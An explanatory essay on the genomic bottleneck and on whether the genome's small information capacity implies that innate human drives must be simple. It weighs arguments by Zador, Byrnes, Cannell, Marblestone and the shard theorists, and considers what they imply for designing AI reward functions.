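# What the genomic bottleneck implies about how simple innate values must be

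## What is the genomic bottleneck, and what counts as an innate value?

The genomic bottleneck is the limit on how much genes can specify about a brain before it has any experience, given how little information the genome can hold. A human genome holds less than a gigabyte, while a complete list of the connections in a human brain would fill several hundred terabytes. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) gave this mismatch its present name in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, though biologists had long known of it. It has since started a debate about motivation, much of it among people who work on artificial intelligence and want to know how evolution gave humans their goals. Several writers infer that genes cannot contain detailed goals, since they cannot list the brain's connections one by one.

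The usual example is the desire to be well regarded by other people. In Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who once worked at the AI company DeepMind, imagines making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires and feeling ashamed. The shame changes behaviour, yet human DNA evolved long before there were scientists, and nothing in it refers to this one. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever contrasted this kind of desire with smell. An odour is a chemical, so genes can build a receptor for it and connect that receptor to the dopamine neurons, which carry reward signals. There is no such receptor for social standing, which the brain has to work out from a great deal of other information. "I'm unaware of a good hypothesis for how it's done," Sutskever said.

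Sutskever is confident that the desire is innate, and cites how reliably it appears, even in people with serious mental and emotional difficulties. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because every infant depends on other people for food and comfort, so everyone could learn the desire even if genes didn't specify it.

### The arithmetic

DNA uses four chemical letters, so each position carries at most 2 bits. One copy of the human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, so it holds at most about 6.2 billion bits, or roughly 775 megabytes. In the podcast episode *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (December 2025), Patel gives the size of the genome as 3 gigabytes, which allows 8 bits for every base pair instead of 2. That figure is about four times too large, but the error hardly matters given the size of the gap described below.

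Most of the 775 megabytes probably does little. A position where any letter would serve equally well carries no instruction, so biologists look for constraint, meaning positions where natural selection removes new mutations because they do harm. In *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans*, Di, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) estimated constraint from genetic variation among living people. They counted a mutation as harmful if it lowers reproductive success by more than about one part in 100,000, and inferred that mutations are harmful at some 7 to 9 per cent of positions in the noncoding genome, which is the large majority of our DNA and does not code for proteins. Positions where a change would alter a protein add nearly one percentage point.

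Other methods give different estimates. Early comparisons between species suggested 5 to 6 per cent, and Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, raised the figure by including DNA whose function is too recent for distantly related mammals to share. Estimates also depend heavily on which species are compared. *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* (2023) reports that 3.1 per cent of bases are constrained across primates and 7.1 per cent across a wider set of mammals, at the same statistical threshold. A tenth is a reasonable round figure for the top of the range. That is about 75 megabytes, which has to cover the whole body. As Marblestone told Patel, much of the genome goes towards having a working cell, and people share a lot of it with yeast.

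Zador counts about 10¹¹ neurons in the human brain, each with more than a thousand synapses, for a total of some 10¹⁴ synapses. Picking out one target among 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits, so a full list of connections needs 10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, around 460 terabytes, not counting the strength of each connection. That is 600,000 times what the whole genome can hold and about six million times what the constrained tenth can hold. (Zador's phrase, "at least six orders of magnitude", slightly overstates the first ratio and is about right for the second.) The problem is specific to large brains. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table of every possible connection among them takes about 90,000 bits, while its genome can hold 200 million.

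This arithmetic rules out only a genome that works as a lookup table with an entry for every synapse. Rules can be far shorter than what they produce. For example, a single rule that connects each neuron to its four nearest neighbours can lay out a grid of any size. Description length is the number of bits in the shortest full description of something in a given language. A multiplication table up to a thousand has a million entries, but its description length is only a line or two because anyone who can multiply can regenerate it. A telephone directory with a million entries has no such shortcut. Description length also depends on the language. "Play Happy Birthday" is a complete instruction only for a pianist who already knows the tune. A genome's language is the chemistry of a growing embryo, and nobody knows how many bits it would take to specify a given goal in that language.

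Experiments can help show how much ability survives compression. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, trained artificial neural networks on various tasks. Alongside each, they trained a far smaller "genomic" network that takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. They then used the small network to rebuild the large one and tested the rebuilt network before training it further. On handwritten digits, it was 94 per cent correct at 322-fold compression and 79 per cent at 1,038-fold, compared with 98 per cent for the fully trained original. On small colour photographs, it scored 76 per cent at 92-fold compression, compared with 89 per cent for the original. In a video game, performance stayed close to perfect up to about 3,500-fold compression.

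So a short set of instructions can produce a competent network, at least for tasks like these. The rebuilt photograph classifiers began ahead of untrained ones but learned no faster. The method also has no close counterpart in nature, because it repeatedly feeds what the large network has learned back into the small one, as if a parent's experience could rewrite its genes. It also achieves far less compression than the human genome does. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The next evolution of AI begins with ours* puts the compression for the cortex alone at 400,000-fold, which is more than current technology can match.

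Zador coined the term "genomic bottleneck" while arguing that animals learn much less of their behaviour than AI researchers suppose, so the term does not imply that a newborn has almost nothing in its head. A colt walks within hours of birth. Deer mice of one species, raised by foster mothers of another, dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Shuvaev and colleagues likewise begin with spiders that build webs soon after birth and monkeys that fear snakes, and ask how the genome can specify so much. Both papers concern wiring and behaviour. Other writers have gone further and inferred simple goals from a small genome.

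### Reflexes, rewards and values

A reward function is the rule that turns an organism's situation into a signal of good or bad, which the organism learns from. A toddler who touches a hot stove feels pain and then avoids the stove. The rule that made the burn count as bad is part of the toddler's reward function. Some parts of that function come from the genes and need no learning, such as the rules that pain is bad and sweetness is good. These parts are called innate drives or primary rewards.

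Money, by contrast, is a learned value, something a person comes to care about through experience. A baby doesn't care about money but may grow up to worry about it. This value depends on a world model, the learned representation of objects, people and events that a brain uses to predict and plan. People use their world model when they know without looking that the milk is in the fridge, or that the shop shuts at eight.

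Discussions of innate values often conflate reflexes, rewards and adult values, which genes would have to supply in different ways. Blinking at a puff of air is an innate reflex. A fixed circuit links the stimulus to the response, so the reflex works the first time and would work even in an animal that could not learn. The pain of grit in the eye is an innate reward, which matters here because it changes later behavior. A cyclist who has felt it starts wearing glasses, though no gene specifies glasses. An adult value such as fairness can also depend on learned concepts. Someone who objects to a tax rule that affects only strangers in another country must first have learned the concepts of tax, rule and country.

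Watching an animal often doesn't show which of these the genes supplied. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised January 2026), Steven Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognise a good song but has no instructions for singing one. The bird practises until its song meets that standard. An observer who heard every member of the species sing alike would have some reason to call the song innate, yet each bird learned to sing it, and the genes supplied only the ability to recognise a good one. The same doubt applies to the deer mice. Zador takes their burrows as evidence of behaviour programs present at birth, but the fostering experiment would come out the same way if genes merely made one shape of tunnel more satisfying to dig than another.

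Such cases call for a broad term, innate value specification, for everything that genes contribute to what a person comes to care about, whether through rewards or in other ways. It includes the pleasure of sweetness, and it would include an inherited tendency to look at faces, which need not involve reward but does affect what a child learns about. Calling fairness an innate value therefore means claiming that genes push ordinary children towards it across a wide range of upbringings. The dispute is over a separate question, how detailed that push has to be.

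### The learning and steering subsystems

Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, also supplied many of the debate's anatomical terms, including the division of the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem consists mainly of the cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum, and takes up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume. On Byrnes's account, it learns from scratch: its outputs are initially no more useful to the animal than random ones, and they improve as experience adjusts its connections. The world model develops there. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate. It produces reflexes, drives and rewards, and so determines what the learning subsystem learns to do. In Marblestone's example, squirrels and people have similar learning machinery, but squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn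 social deception because different signals train it.

The steering subsystem has its own senses. The superior colliculus, a visual centre in the brainstem, detects motion, faces and threats before the cortex has finished processing the scene. In mice, a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird connects directly to one that makes the animal run. None of these circuits could recognise an admired scientist. In Byrnes's terms, the idea of the colleague belongs to the learning subsystem and the shame starts in the steering subsystem, so the puzzle is how the idea triggers the shame.

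Learning from scratch, as Byrnes uses the term, still allows genes to fix the learning rules, the large-scale wiring between regions and how fast each region learns. A cortex with 50,000 different learning rules in 50,000 places would qualify. The steering subsystem can also change with experience. For example, one circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes the animal more aggressive as it keeps winning fights. Byrnes compares this circuit to a counter, with a single adjustable quantity in an otherwise fixed mechanism, whereas the learning subsystem has an enormous number of adjustable quantities.

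Byrnes offers this as a hypothesis and is unsure how many neuroscientists would accept it. Some developmental researchers argue that the brainstem, not the cortex, controls a newborn's movements. The cortex also looks broadly similar from one region to the next, as a general-purpose learning device might, though opinions differ on how far the similarity goes. Surveys of cell types offer some further support. Experiments on infants are hard to interpret. Researchers have disagreed for decades over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue, and a three-month-old has already had about 4 million waking seconds to learn. Marblestone finds the theory persuasive but calls it "far from validated in its details".

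Zador's account does not fit the division neatly either. Human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, and monkeys raised without seeing faces prefer them when they first see them. Zador suggests that inborn circuitry provides a scaffold for recognising faces, while particular people are learned from experience, and he mentions an area of the cortex that specialises in faces. If Byrnes is right, all of the cortex's knowledge of faces is learned, and any preference the monkeys did not learn must come from the brainstem.

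## How do people argue from a small genome to simple drives?

Writers who argue from a small genome to simple goals, and sometimes on to the design of AI, make different parts of the case in different essays, comment threads and interviews. Put together, the case has six steps:

1. The genome can hold only a small amount of information.
2. An adult's values, written out in full, would take up a great deal of space, and they refer to things such as money and scientists, for which a newborn has no concepts.
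3. So genes can't contain those values and must supply something much more compact.
4. What they supply is a set of rewards, together with learning biases, which are inherited tendencies to attend to, learn or associate some things more readily than others.
5. People grow up with rich values, so compact rewards can produce rich values.
6. So engineers might give an AI rich values by writing a compact set of rewards.

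Step 1 is secure and step 2 is plausible. From there on, each step needs support that the earlier ones don't give.

### What the later steps assume

The size comparison is easy to get wrong because the several hundred terabytes measure the brain's wiring, and much of what the wiring stores, such as the way to the station, has little to do with what anyone values. Byrnes guessed at the size of the values alone in a comment on *The heritability of human values* (2022), an essay by the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller. Byrnes likes a brand of chocolate, the Charles River, a neighbour called Dani and thousands of other particular things. He thought that describing everything an adult likes or wants might take millions or billions of lines. At 80 characters a line, a million lines take up 80 megabytes, about the size of the constrained tenth of the genome, while a billion lines would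 be a hundred times the size of the whole genome.

The point about missing concepts is stronger, because a genome of any size couldn't contain information about Dani. Genes can affect a liking for Dani only through something that was in place before the two neighbours met. This is a reason to expect the influence to be indirect, but it could still be elaborate.

Miller objects to inferring simple contents from a small genome. Miller points out that genes build hearts with a detailed and specialised design, even though nobody thinks the genome specifies the position of every cell. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, whose theory Miller was criticising, replied that a hard-wired circuit would have great difficulty locating a concept that forms during life. Hearts don't raise this problem, since their parts don't depend on what a person has learned. The reply may be a good one, but it concerns where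 the brain stores concepts and doesn't depend on the size of the genome.

Step 4 singles out rewards and learning biases, but many other things are compact too. Genes could supply finished circuits, as Zador believes they do for burrow digging in deer mice. *Evolution could encode the brain in DNA*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, suggests a stranger possibility, that genetic instructions could operate on a brain after it has learned something, for example by copying a circuit from one region to another. The essay gives no evidence that this happens, but a few such instructions would need very little DNA, so the size of the genome can't rule them out.

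"Learning biases" is also a broad term. Zador told Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory that people learn language easily because they have circuits "primed and ready" for it. If that counts as a learning bias, step 4 allows almost anything short of a ready-made value, and few people would deny it. A narrower version, in which values come almost entirely from rewards, would be more informative. Byrnes holds something close to this in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, which traces all human desires, including those for compassion and justice, directly or indirectly to the innate reward function. Beren Millidge, a neuroscience and AI researcher who draws heavily on Byrnes, argues instead in *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) that values are mainly concepts people absorb from language without needing any reward, and that low-level rewards are only part of what connects those concepts to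 behaviour. Millidge warns that the account is speculative and probably wrong in many details, but it shows that someone can accept a small genome and still doubt that values come mostly from rewards.

Step 5 treats humans as proof that compact rewards can produce rich values, but this holds only if step 4 is right. Otherwise, some of the richness may come from whatever else the genes supplied. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition and several thousand years of social and cultural evolution. On their account, much of what people call values comes from this social and cultural history, so a modest inheritance could be enough for humans but produce little without a human society around it.

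The choice of rewards also matters. Byrnes has known a couple of high-functioning sociopaths well, and he reports that they understood the world and themselves, though such people seem to lack some of the usual social instincts. This evidence is anecdotal, but if he is right, removing a few items from the reward function can change a person's values a great deal while leaving intelligence intact.

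Step 6 would require engineers to know which rewards to write. Sarma and Hay propose a more modest approach, starting an AI with a rough mammalian goal structure and letting it refine its understanding of human values by observing people.

### Cannell's universal learning machine

Jacob Cannell gave a sweeping version of the argument in *The brain as a universal learning machine* (2015). A universal learning machine starts with a learning algorithm, an initial utility function that determines what counts as good, and a prior (starting assumptions that make some things easier to learn than others). It learns the rest. Cannell thinks the human brain is such a machine with a small library of simple innate circuits added. On this view, adding numbers, forming sentences, walking and courtship are all learned skills. The opposing view, evolved modularity, which Cannell associates with the psychologists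 Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, holds that the brain is a collection of specialised, largely innate mechanisms.

Cannell's case rests partly on the limits of the genome. He argues that a cell uses energy every time it copies extra DNA, and that evolution finds short solutions far more easily than long ones. He concedes that these pressures are hard to quantify. The energy burden can't be severe, since cells copy the whole human genome even though about nine-tenths of it shows no sign of evolutionary constraint.

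Cannell's experimental evidence is better. In 2000, Sharma and colleagues rerouted the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the auditory cortex, which developed the features of visual cortex and began to process images, though not quite as well as normal visual cortex does. Some blind people who navigate by echoes use their visual cortex to interpret the clicks. A critic on LessWrong answered that each region normally does the same job in different people and even in different species, which suggests a built-in plan. Cannell replied that location could explain much of this, since the visual area may become visual because it is closest to the input from the eyes. These findings support the idea that the cortex learns its contents, but they provide little evidence about rewards, because even a very flexible cortex could learn from an elaborate reward system.

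Cannell also estimates that, measured in information, the adult mind is "99.999% a cultural/memetic construct". He later put the capacity of the synapses in the cortex and cerebellum at about 10¹⁵ bits and the genome at about 10⁹ bits, which would give a similar percentage. But this comparison counts everything a person learns as culture, including how objects fall, which children everywhere learn from the same physical world. It also measures only how much information is stored, not how much influence that information has. A squirrel and a person could each get nearly all their stored information from experience and still want different things because of a small difference in their genes.

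Cannell called the reward system "somewhat complicated" and thought that specifying it, along with the learning machinery, takes up most of the genome's complexity. But he first suggested that an infant's emotions vary only along a single scale from happy to sad. When a reader objected that surprise, fear and embarrassment also appear early, he accepted surprise and fear but remained doubtful about embarrassment.

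### Shard theory's crude rewards

Shard theory, which Pope and Turner developed in a series of essays in 2022, is mainly about how values form. They describe values as "shards", learned heuristics that particular situations activate. For example, someone's tendency to comfort crying children might affect their behaviour only when they hear a child cry. Pope and Turner compare most shards to a bacterium or a thermostat rather than a miniature person with plans of its own. On their account, shards grow out of "crude, genetically hard-coded reward circuitry", and they credit Byrnes with much of the neuroscience behind this.

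Miller took "crude" to mean that people inherit only a few simple values and that upbringing supplies the rest, and he called this a relatively blank-slate view. The shard theorists were a bit surprised and replied that their theory is mostly about how genes can influence values. They said it doesn't strongly predict any particular level of heritability, though it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism. Turner doubts that the genome can specify a circuit that fires if and only if a person is thinking about death. His example suggests a better reading, in which a circuit is crude if it responds to noises, shapes and sensations rather than ideas. Crude circuits in this sense can still be numerous and strongly affect behaviour.

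Byrnes, whose work the theory builds on, said he wouldn't have chosen the word "simple". He considers the reward circuitry "rather complex and intricate in its own way" and estimated that describing it would take perhaps thousands of lines of pseudocode (informal code meant for people to read). He finds it simple only compared with an adult's desires, which he thinks could take millions or billions of lines.

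### A thousand lines of code

People sometimes compare evolution to the long initial training of an AI model. In a December 2025 conversation with Marblestone, Dwarkesh Patel wondered how that could be right when so little information passes through the genome. He suggested that a small genome could be enough if evolution mainly discovered good reward functions. A reward function written in the programming language Python is "literally a line", he said, and a thousand such lines would take up very little space.

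A thousand lines of code at 80 characters each would occupy 80 kilobytes, about a thousandth of the constrained part of the genome. But a line of code can be short because it calls on other code. One line is enough to subtract reward whenever an insect skitters into view, if other code can already recognise a skittering insect. Patel recognised this difficulty and said that the rules about spiders and the rules about love would both have to plug into the steering subsystem's visual system. Marblestone agreed that this was complicated, and thought it was a reason to expect much of the genome's information about the brain to go into wiring those circuits. When Patel asked how many letters of DNA that would take, Marblestone said he didn't know.

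Marblestone answered "Yes" to the thousand lines, but earlier in the conversation he had said that evolution may have built "a lot of complexity" into the brain's loss functions. A loss function measures an AI system's error, which training aims to reduce. AI researchers usually prefer mathematically simple loss functions, such as one that penalises a model for failing to predict the next word. Marblestone suspects that the brain has many loss functions, for different areas and stages of development. He includes rules about spiders, friends, mothers, mating, social groups and eye contact in the reward code.

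His essay in Asterisk gives a reason the list might have to be long. An animal couldn't learn much from rewards for survival and reproduction alone, because the signal would come only after it had died or failed to mate. It needs more immediate rewards, for warmth, food, play and exploration, that lead it to learn useful skills early in life.

### Simple compared with what?

Byrnes and Cannell disagree less about the amount of code than their labels suggest. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes places himself on the "pro-complexity" side and Cannell on the "pro-simplicity" side. But when Byrnes proposed thousands of lines of pseudocode for the human reward function, Cannell said that sounded reasonable.

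They disagree about what those lines contain. Byrnes thinks people innately like the look of some landscapes, because an animal in the wrong habitat may die before it can learn from the mistake. Cannell thinks no special reward is needed, because a general drive for information explains nearly everything about human taste in scenery. Byrnes also thinks there is an innate drive for status, while Cannell thinks infants have a general drive to control whatever affects them and soon learn that other people's opinions affect them. We can't tell who is right from a line count, because either a few general drives or a long list of specific ones could fit within it.

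Even the complicated version has simple parts. The landscape preference Byrnes has in mind would be a response to a visual pattern far too basic to identify water or a tree. He cites evidence that the innate face detector in the human brainstem actually detects three dark blobs in a rough triangle, a pattern that faces contain. In *Two subsystems* (revised January 2026), he compares the steering subsystem to tax software, which has many separate rules about which form to attach in which state. Each rule is easy to follow, but no formula generates them all, so the full list is long. Each entry in a reward function like this would be crude, but the whole would be complicated, so both Marblestone and the shard theorists could be describing it correctly.

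The reward circuits might be more complicated than the cortex, even though they are much smaller. Marblestone likens enlarging the cortex to turning a three-layer AI model into an eight-layer one, which takes hardly any more code because the layers repeat. The reward circuits' rules differ from one another, so each needs its own instructions.

The argument fails if "compact" means different things in step 3 and step 6. In step 3, the genes' contribution has to be small compared with the wiring of an adult brain, but in step 6 it has to be small enough for engineers to write and check. The natural comparison in step 6 is with the one-line objectives engineers use now. Several thousand lines of rules about mothers, friends and spiders, many of them still unidentified, could fit in a genome and easily count as compact in step 3, yet still be more than a team of engineers could get right.

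## Is the genome really too small to hold detailed goals?

Byrnes guessed that the innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, and an adult's desires millions or billions. For comparison with the genome, suppose the innate part takes 5,000 lines at 50 bytes each, rather than the 80 characters used earlier, because lines of code are often short. Nobody knows how much of the constrained 75 megabytes affects what a person wants, so the table compares each description with all of the constrained DNA, a tenth of it and a hundredth of it.

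| Description | Size | All constrained DNA (75 MB) | A tenth (7.5 MB) | A hundredth (0.75 MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innate rewards, 5,000 lines | 250 KB | fills 0.3% | fills 3% | fills 33% |
| Adult desires, 1 million lines | 50 MB | fills 67% | 7 times too big | 67 times too big |
| Adult desires, 1 billion lines | 50 GB | 670 times too big | 6,700 times too big | 67,000 times too big |

The innate rewards fit in every column, and a billion lines don't fit in any. A million lines about one person's likes would fit only if they took up two-thirds of the constrained DNA, leaving a third to build the body.

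### How much depends on guesses

Byrnes's estimate for the innate part is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Book review*, on Gareth Leng's *The Heart of the Brain*, he guesses that pseudocode for the human hypothalamus would run to a few thousand lines, "Certainly not millions". He calls this a low-confidence feeling, and part of his reason is that only 25,000 genes have to build the whole brain and body. Since the estimate is low partly because the genome is small, using it to show that innate goals fit in the genome would be circular.

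He also has a better reason, which comes from working through what is known about one group of neurons in the hypothalamus that makes an animal eat more. He found its rules complicated but not hopelessly so. He thinks the hypothalamus has dozens of such groups, perhaps hundreds. If there are a hundred, 5,000 lines would allow 50 for each. A coarse wiring map of the hypothalamus is also short. A team led by Larry Swanson divided it into 130 regions and found 7,982 of the 16,770 possible connections between them. Recording whether each possible connection exists takes 16,770 bits, or about 2 kilobytes, though this leaves out what the cells in each region do.

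A byte of pseudocode also isn't equivalent to a byte of DNA. The rule that hungry animals tolerate more pain is easy to write as a line of code, but a brain needs cells that detect hunger and some way for them to dampen pain. Suppose, pessimistically, that every line needed a new protein. A typical human protein has about 400 amino acids, each encoded by three letters of DNA, so it takes 1,200 letters, or 300 bytes. Five thousand proteins would take 1.5 megabytes, six times as much as the pseudocode but still only 2 per cent of the constrained DNA. The limit looks much tighter if one counts genes instead of letters, because 5,000 proteins would use up a quarter of our 20,000 or so protein-coding genes, which is hard to believe.

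A new rule often doesn't need a new protein, because the brain can reuse molecules that the body makes anyway. For example, the hormone vasopressin helps to adjust the composition of urine and also plays a part in social and sexual behaviour. Once an animal has vasopressin, a new use for it requires only the DNA that makes certain neurons release it or respond to it. So sharing DNA with the rest of the body leaves less of the genome free for goals, but also reduces how much DNA each goal needs. The table includes only the first effect, so its last column may be too pessimistic.

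Compression matters more for the adult list. If the list could be compressed tenfold, a million lines would take 5 megabytes and fit in a tenth of the constrained DNA, but a billion lines would still take 5 gigabytes, more than six times the size of the whole genome. Much greater compression seems unlikely, because a list of one person's likes has about as little pattern as a telephone directory.

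### The "gene shortage"

Around 2000, biologists debated a similar limit but counted genes instead of bits. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *Human Natures*, the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich argued that 100,000 or so genes could never determine the 100 trillion connections in a human brain. The first drafts of the human genome, published soon afterwards, seemed to strengthen his case. Nicholas Wade reported in *Genome's Riddle* that textbooks had long estimated 100,000 human genes, but that the number now looked much closer to the roundworm's 19,098 and the fruit fly's 13,601.

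In *Genes and Cultures*, Ehrlich and Feldman (2003) used this "gene shortage" to argue against behavioural geneticists and against evolutionary psychologists, who explain much of human behaviour by natural selection. By the count they used, people have only three times as many genes as fruit flies. They doubted that a few extra genes could explain why people, unlike flies, marry, establish charities, build hydrogen bombs and compose sonatas.

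The psychologist Gary Marcus replied in *The Birth of the Mind* that there is no shortage, because what a gene does depends on its context, and the effects of genes cascade as the brain develops, according to Simpatico's review of the book. In a passage on Quotewise, Marcus agrees that a CD-ROM's worth of information couldn't store a picture of an embryo dot by dot, but says that it can describe a process for building one. He compares this to painting, where an artist has far less to remember to paint any tree of a certain kind than to paint a particular Ponderosa pine.

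The number of genes an animal has is a poor guide to the complexity of its nervous system. The roundworm has about as many genes as a person but only 302 neurons, while a human brain has some 300 million times as many. A gene count also leaves out most of the constrained DNA, because most of it doesn't code for proteins. Much of this noncoding DNA is thought to control when and where genes are active, so two animals with the same genes can use them very differently.

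*Complex computation from developmental priors* (Barabási, Beynon and colleagues, 2023) models how a few genes acting together could wire a large network. Each artificial neuron has a profile of active genes, and a small table gives the effect of each pair of genes on a connection. Two neurons' profiles and the table determine the strength of the connection between them. In one version, each gene is most active at one point on a sheet of neurons and less active further away. Three numbers describe where a gene is active, two for the position of its peak and one for its spread, however many neurons the sheet contains.

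Barabási and colleagues trained these rules instead of the individual connections. Their network had about 622,000 connections, and it recognised more than 80 per cent of handwritten digits using rules specified by roughly 155 numbers, a four-thousandfold compression. That is about four times the compression that Shuvaev and colleagues achieved at similar accuracy. But a simpler network without the spatial pattern needed half as many numbers as it had connections to pass 80 per cent. The larger compression depended on neighbouring neurons having similar connections, which suits images, where neighbouring dots tend to belong together, but a list of unrelated likes has no such pattern to exploit.

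Combining genes doesn't remove the limit on information either. If everything else stays the same, a genome of 6.2 billion bits can specify at most 2 to the power of 6.2 billion different organisms, however its genes combine. That number is huge but finite, and the table's comparisons in bytes still apply. Marcus's reply refutes the argument from the number of genes, but not Zador's argument from the number of bits.

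Ehrlich and Feldman had anticipated part of the reply. They conceded that a few genes might in theory program millions of behaviours, as a mountain stream can produce a complex delta on the plain below. But they argued that human behaviour would then be very stereotyped, and that evolution would struggle to change one part of it. Making women more attracted to affluent men would be like moving one channel of the delta by altering the flow of the stream, when it would be much easier to throw rocks into the channel (changing the environment). This objection is about how easily evolution can adjust behaviour, so it would apply even if the genome had unlimited space.

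Ehrlich and Feldman also doubted that genes could easily program different mating strategies into male and female brains. The anthropologist Edward Hagen replied, in a comment published alongside their article, that natural selection had "programmed" uteruses in females but not males. His example shows that genes can build something elaborate in only one sex, but it isn't evidence that they have done so for mating preferences.

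Two other commentators, Marc Hauser and Richard Wrangham, complained that Ehrlich and Feldman were attacking a straw man, since nobody believes in complete genetic determinism. Ehrlich and Feldman were surely right that genes can't control people's individual choices, but genes could still encode detailed innate drives.

### What small animals inherit

Spiders are the usual example of how much behaviour an animal can inherit. A spider can build a web soon after hatching with a tiny fraction of our neurons, so a brain doesn't need to be large to hold elaborate innate behaviour. But spiders are less useful as evidence about small genomes, because some have genomes as long as ours.

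Honeybees are a better test. A honeybee has about a million neurons. Its genome has roughly 240 million base pairs and can hold at most 60 megabytes, which is a thirteenth of what the human genome can hold and less than the constrained tenth of our genome can. Yet bees inherit part of a method for navigating by the sun. In a passage from *The Birth of the Mind* on Goodreads, Marcus describes the inherited part as a mathematical function that relates the sun's position to the bee's orientation. The bee learns some of the values in the function from experience, because the sun's path varies with latitude and season. Bees raised with only morning light can still steer by the sun in the evening, so they can't simply have memorised where the sun was at each time of day.

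Honeybees show that the human genome is large enough to hold some detailed innate behaviour. The whole bee genome, which encodes the bee's body as well as its navigation, takes up less space than our constrained DNA. Navigation isn't a goal, but a goal could be just as detailed without taking more space. An innate desire for a well-made web, for instance, might need a description of the web and a way of detecting faults in it. That description could be short, since a few rules applied many times could produce a web, as with the grid of neurons described earlier.

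But the bee's inherited rule is very different from a list of everything an adult values. The sun has crossed the sky for every generation of bees, so selection could build the rule over millions of years and pass it to every bee. An adult's list has thousands of unrelated entries, and many of them, like Byrnes's neighbour Dani, are new in each lifetime.

### The genome as a generative model

*The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024) gives an account of development that complicates counting the genome's bits. Mitchell and Cheney compare the genome to part of a generative model, an AI system that produces new examples of a kind of thing. Their main comparison is with an autoencoder. One half of an autoencoder compresses each training image into a short set of numbers, and the other half, the decoder, expands such numbers into an image. An autoencoder trained on pictures of horses can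 then produce pictures of new horses. In their account, evolution did the compressing, the genome holds the compressed result, and the growing embryo acts as the decoder.

Mitchell and Cheney think that most DNA relates to the body indirectly, just as the numbers in the middle of an autoencoder don't correspond one by one to legs and manes. Most traits depend on many genetic variants with tiny effects, and most variants affect several traits. The genome also doesn't have to describe how proteins fold or how cells stick together, because physics and chemistry determine both. Unlike an artificial decoder, an embryo builds new decoding machinery as it grows, because each new type of cell uses a different part of the DNA.

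This also helps to answer Ehrlich and Feldman's objection about the delta. Mitchell and Cheney point out that breeders can increase one trait without changing the average of the others, even when the same genes affect them all. They favour combinations of variants whose effects add up for the chosen trait and cancel out for the rest. Similarly, AI systems that generate faces can change someone's age or add glasses without changing the rest of the face. So evolution may be able to adjust one innate drive without disturbing the others, though neither example shows how often it does.

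If Mitchell and Cheney are right, the table's last two columns are somewhat artificial, because the instructions for goals don't occupy a separate hundredth of the genome. The same DNA may help shape the liver, the cortex and a fear of heights. The egg, the laws of physics and the surroundings also contribute information to the finished brain. Cosmides and Tooby made a similar point in the 1980s. A genome doesn't need to specify everything about how objects move if every child will grow up among moving objects. Likewise, it doesn't need a full description of a mother if nearly every infant has a caregiver.

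A good decoder can add a great deal of detail, but the genome still can't choose each detail separately. A few hundred numbers may be enough to produce a picture of a horse with every hair in place, but they can't specify every possible arrangement of hairs. In living things, chance also fills in some of the detail. Genetically identical animals raised in nearly identical conditions still turn out differently, and selection can't have designed the features that vary at random among them. Mitchell and Cheney leave open how much of development comes from cells and tissues organising themselves, and they don't estimate how many bits of DNA a given structure needs, so estimates like those in the table could be much too high or much too low.

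### How tight is the limit?

At 50 bytes a line, the constrained DNA has room for 1.5 million lines, a tenth of it has room for 150,000, and a hundredth has room for 15,000. Byrnes's few thousand lines would fit in even the smallest of these, and so would a reward function three times as long. A tenth of the constrained DNA could hold a thousand separate likes and fears, each with a hundred lines to describe what triggers it and what it makes us do. Selection may have been too slow to produce that much detail, but that limit is separate from the genome's capacity.

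The genome is therefore too small to hold a full list of one adult's values if that list runs to billions of lines, and probably too small if it runs to millions. But its size gives hardly any reason to think that innate goals are few or simple.

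## Could genes point directly at a learned concept?

In 2022, Alex Turner argued that genes can't make people afraid of death by detecting thoughts about death, no matter how much DNA is available to specify the detector. A newborn has no concept of death. As a child learns about the world, some set of neurons comes to represent death. A circuit that fired if and only if a person was thinking about death would need a connection to those neurons, but the genome can't specify in advance which neurons they will be or what pattern of activity among them will represent death.

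This problem is called information inaccessibility, and Turner arrived at it by thinking about AI. Suppose engineers want an AI that values trees. Once trained, the AI will have some internal representation of trees, but the engineers can't predict where in the network it will form or what it will look like, so before training they can't write code that reads off how many trees the AI believes there are. Turner argues that the same problem applies to the genome and the concepts in an adult brain.

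The senses are different, because the retina and the nerve fibres leading from it develop in predictable places. Genes could build a circuit that takes its input from those fibres and triggers a reward at the sight of a cute face. Turner has no objection to such circuits, but he does object to innate detectors for thoughts, such as the thought of cheating on a partner, gaining power or falling for a scam. His list also includes the thought that someone else has higher status, which is close to what Sutskever's example seems to need. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, Byrnes gives another case, a direct desire for many biological descendants. Natural selection might be expected to favour this desire, but the genome can't pick out the neurons that will represent the idea, and some people never acquire it.

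Turner denies only that genes supply a circuit dedicated to detecting the concept of death. Genes do help to build the whole brain, and almost everyone ends up with a concept of death and some fear of it. But people might fear death because it would end everything else they care about, and that fear would not need a dedicated circuit.

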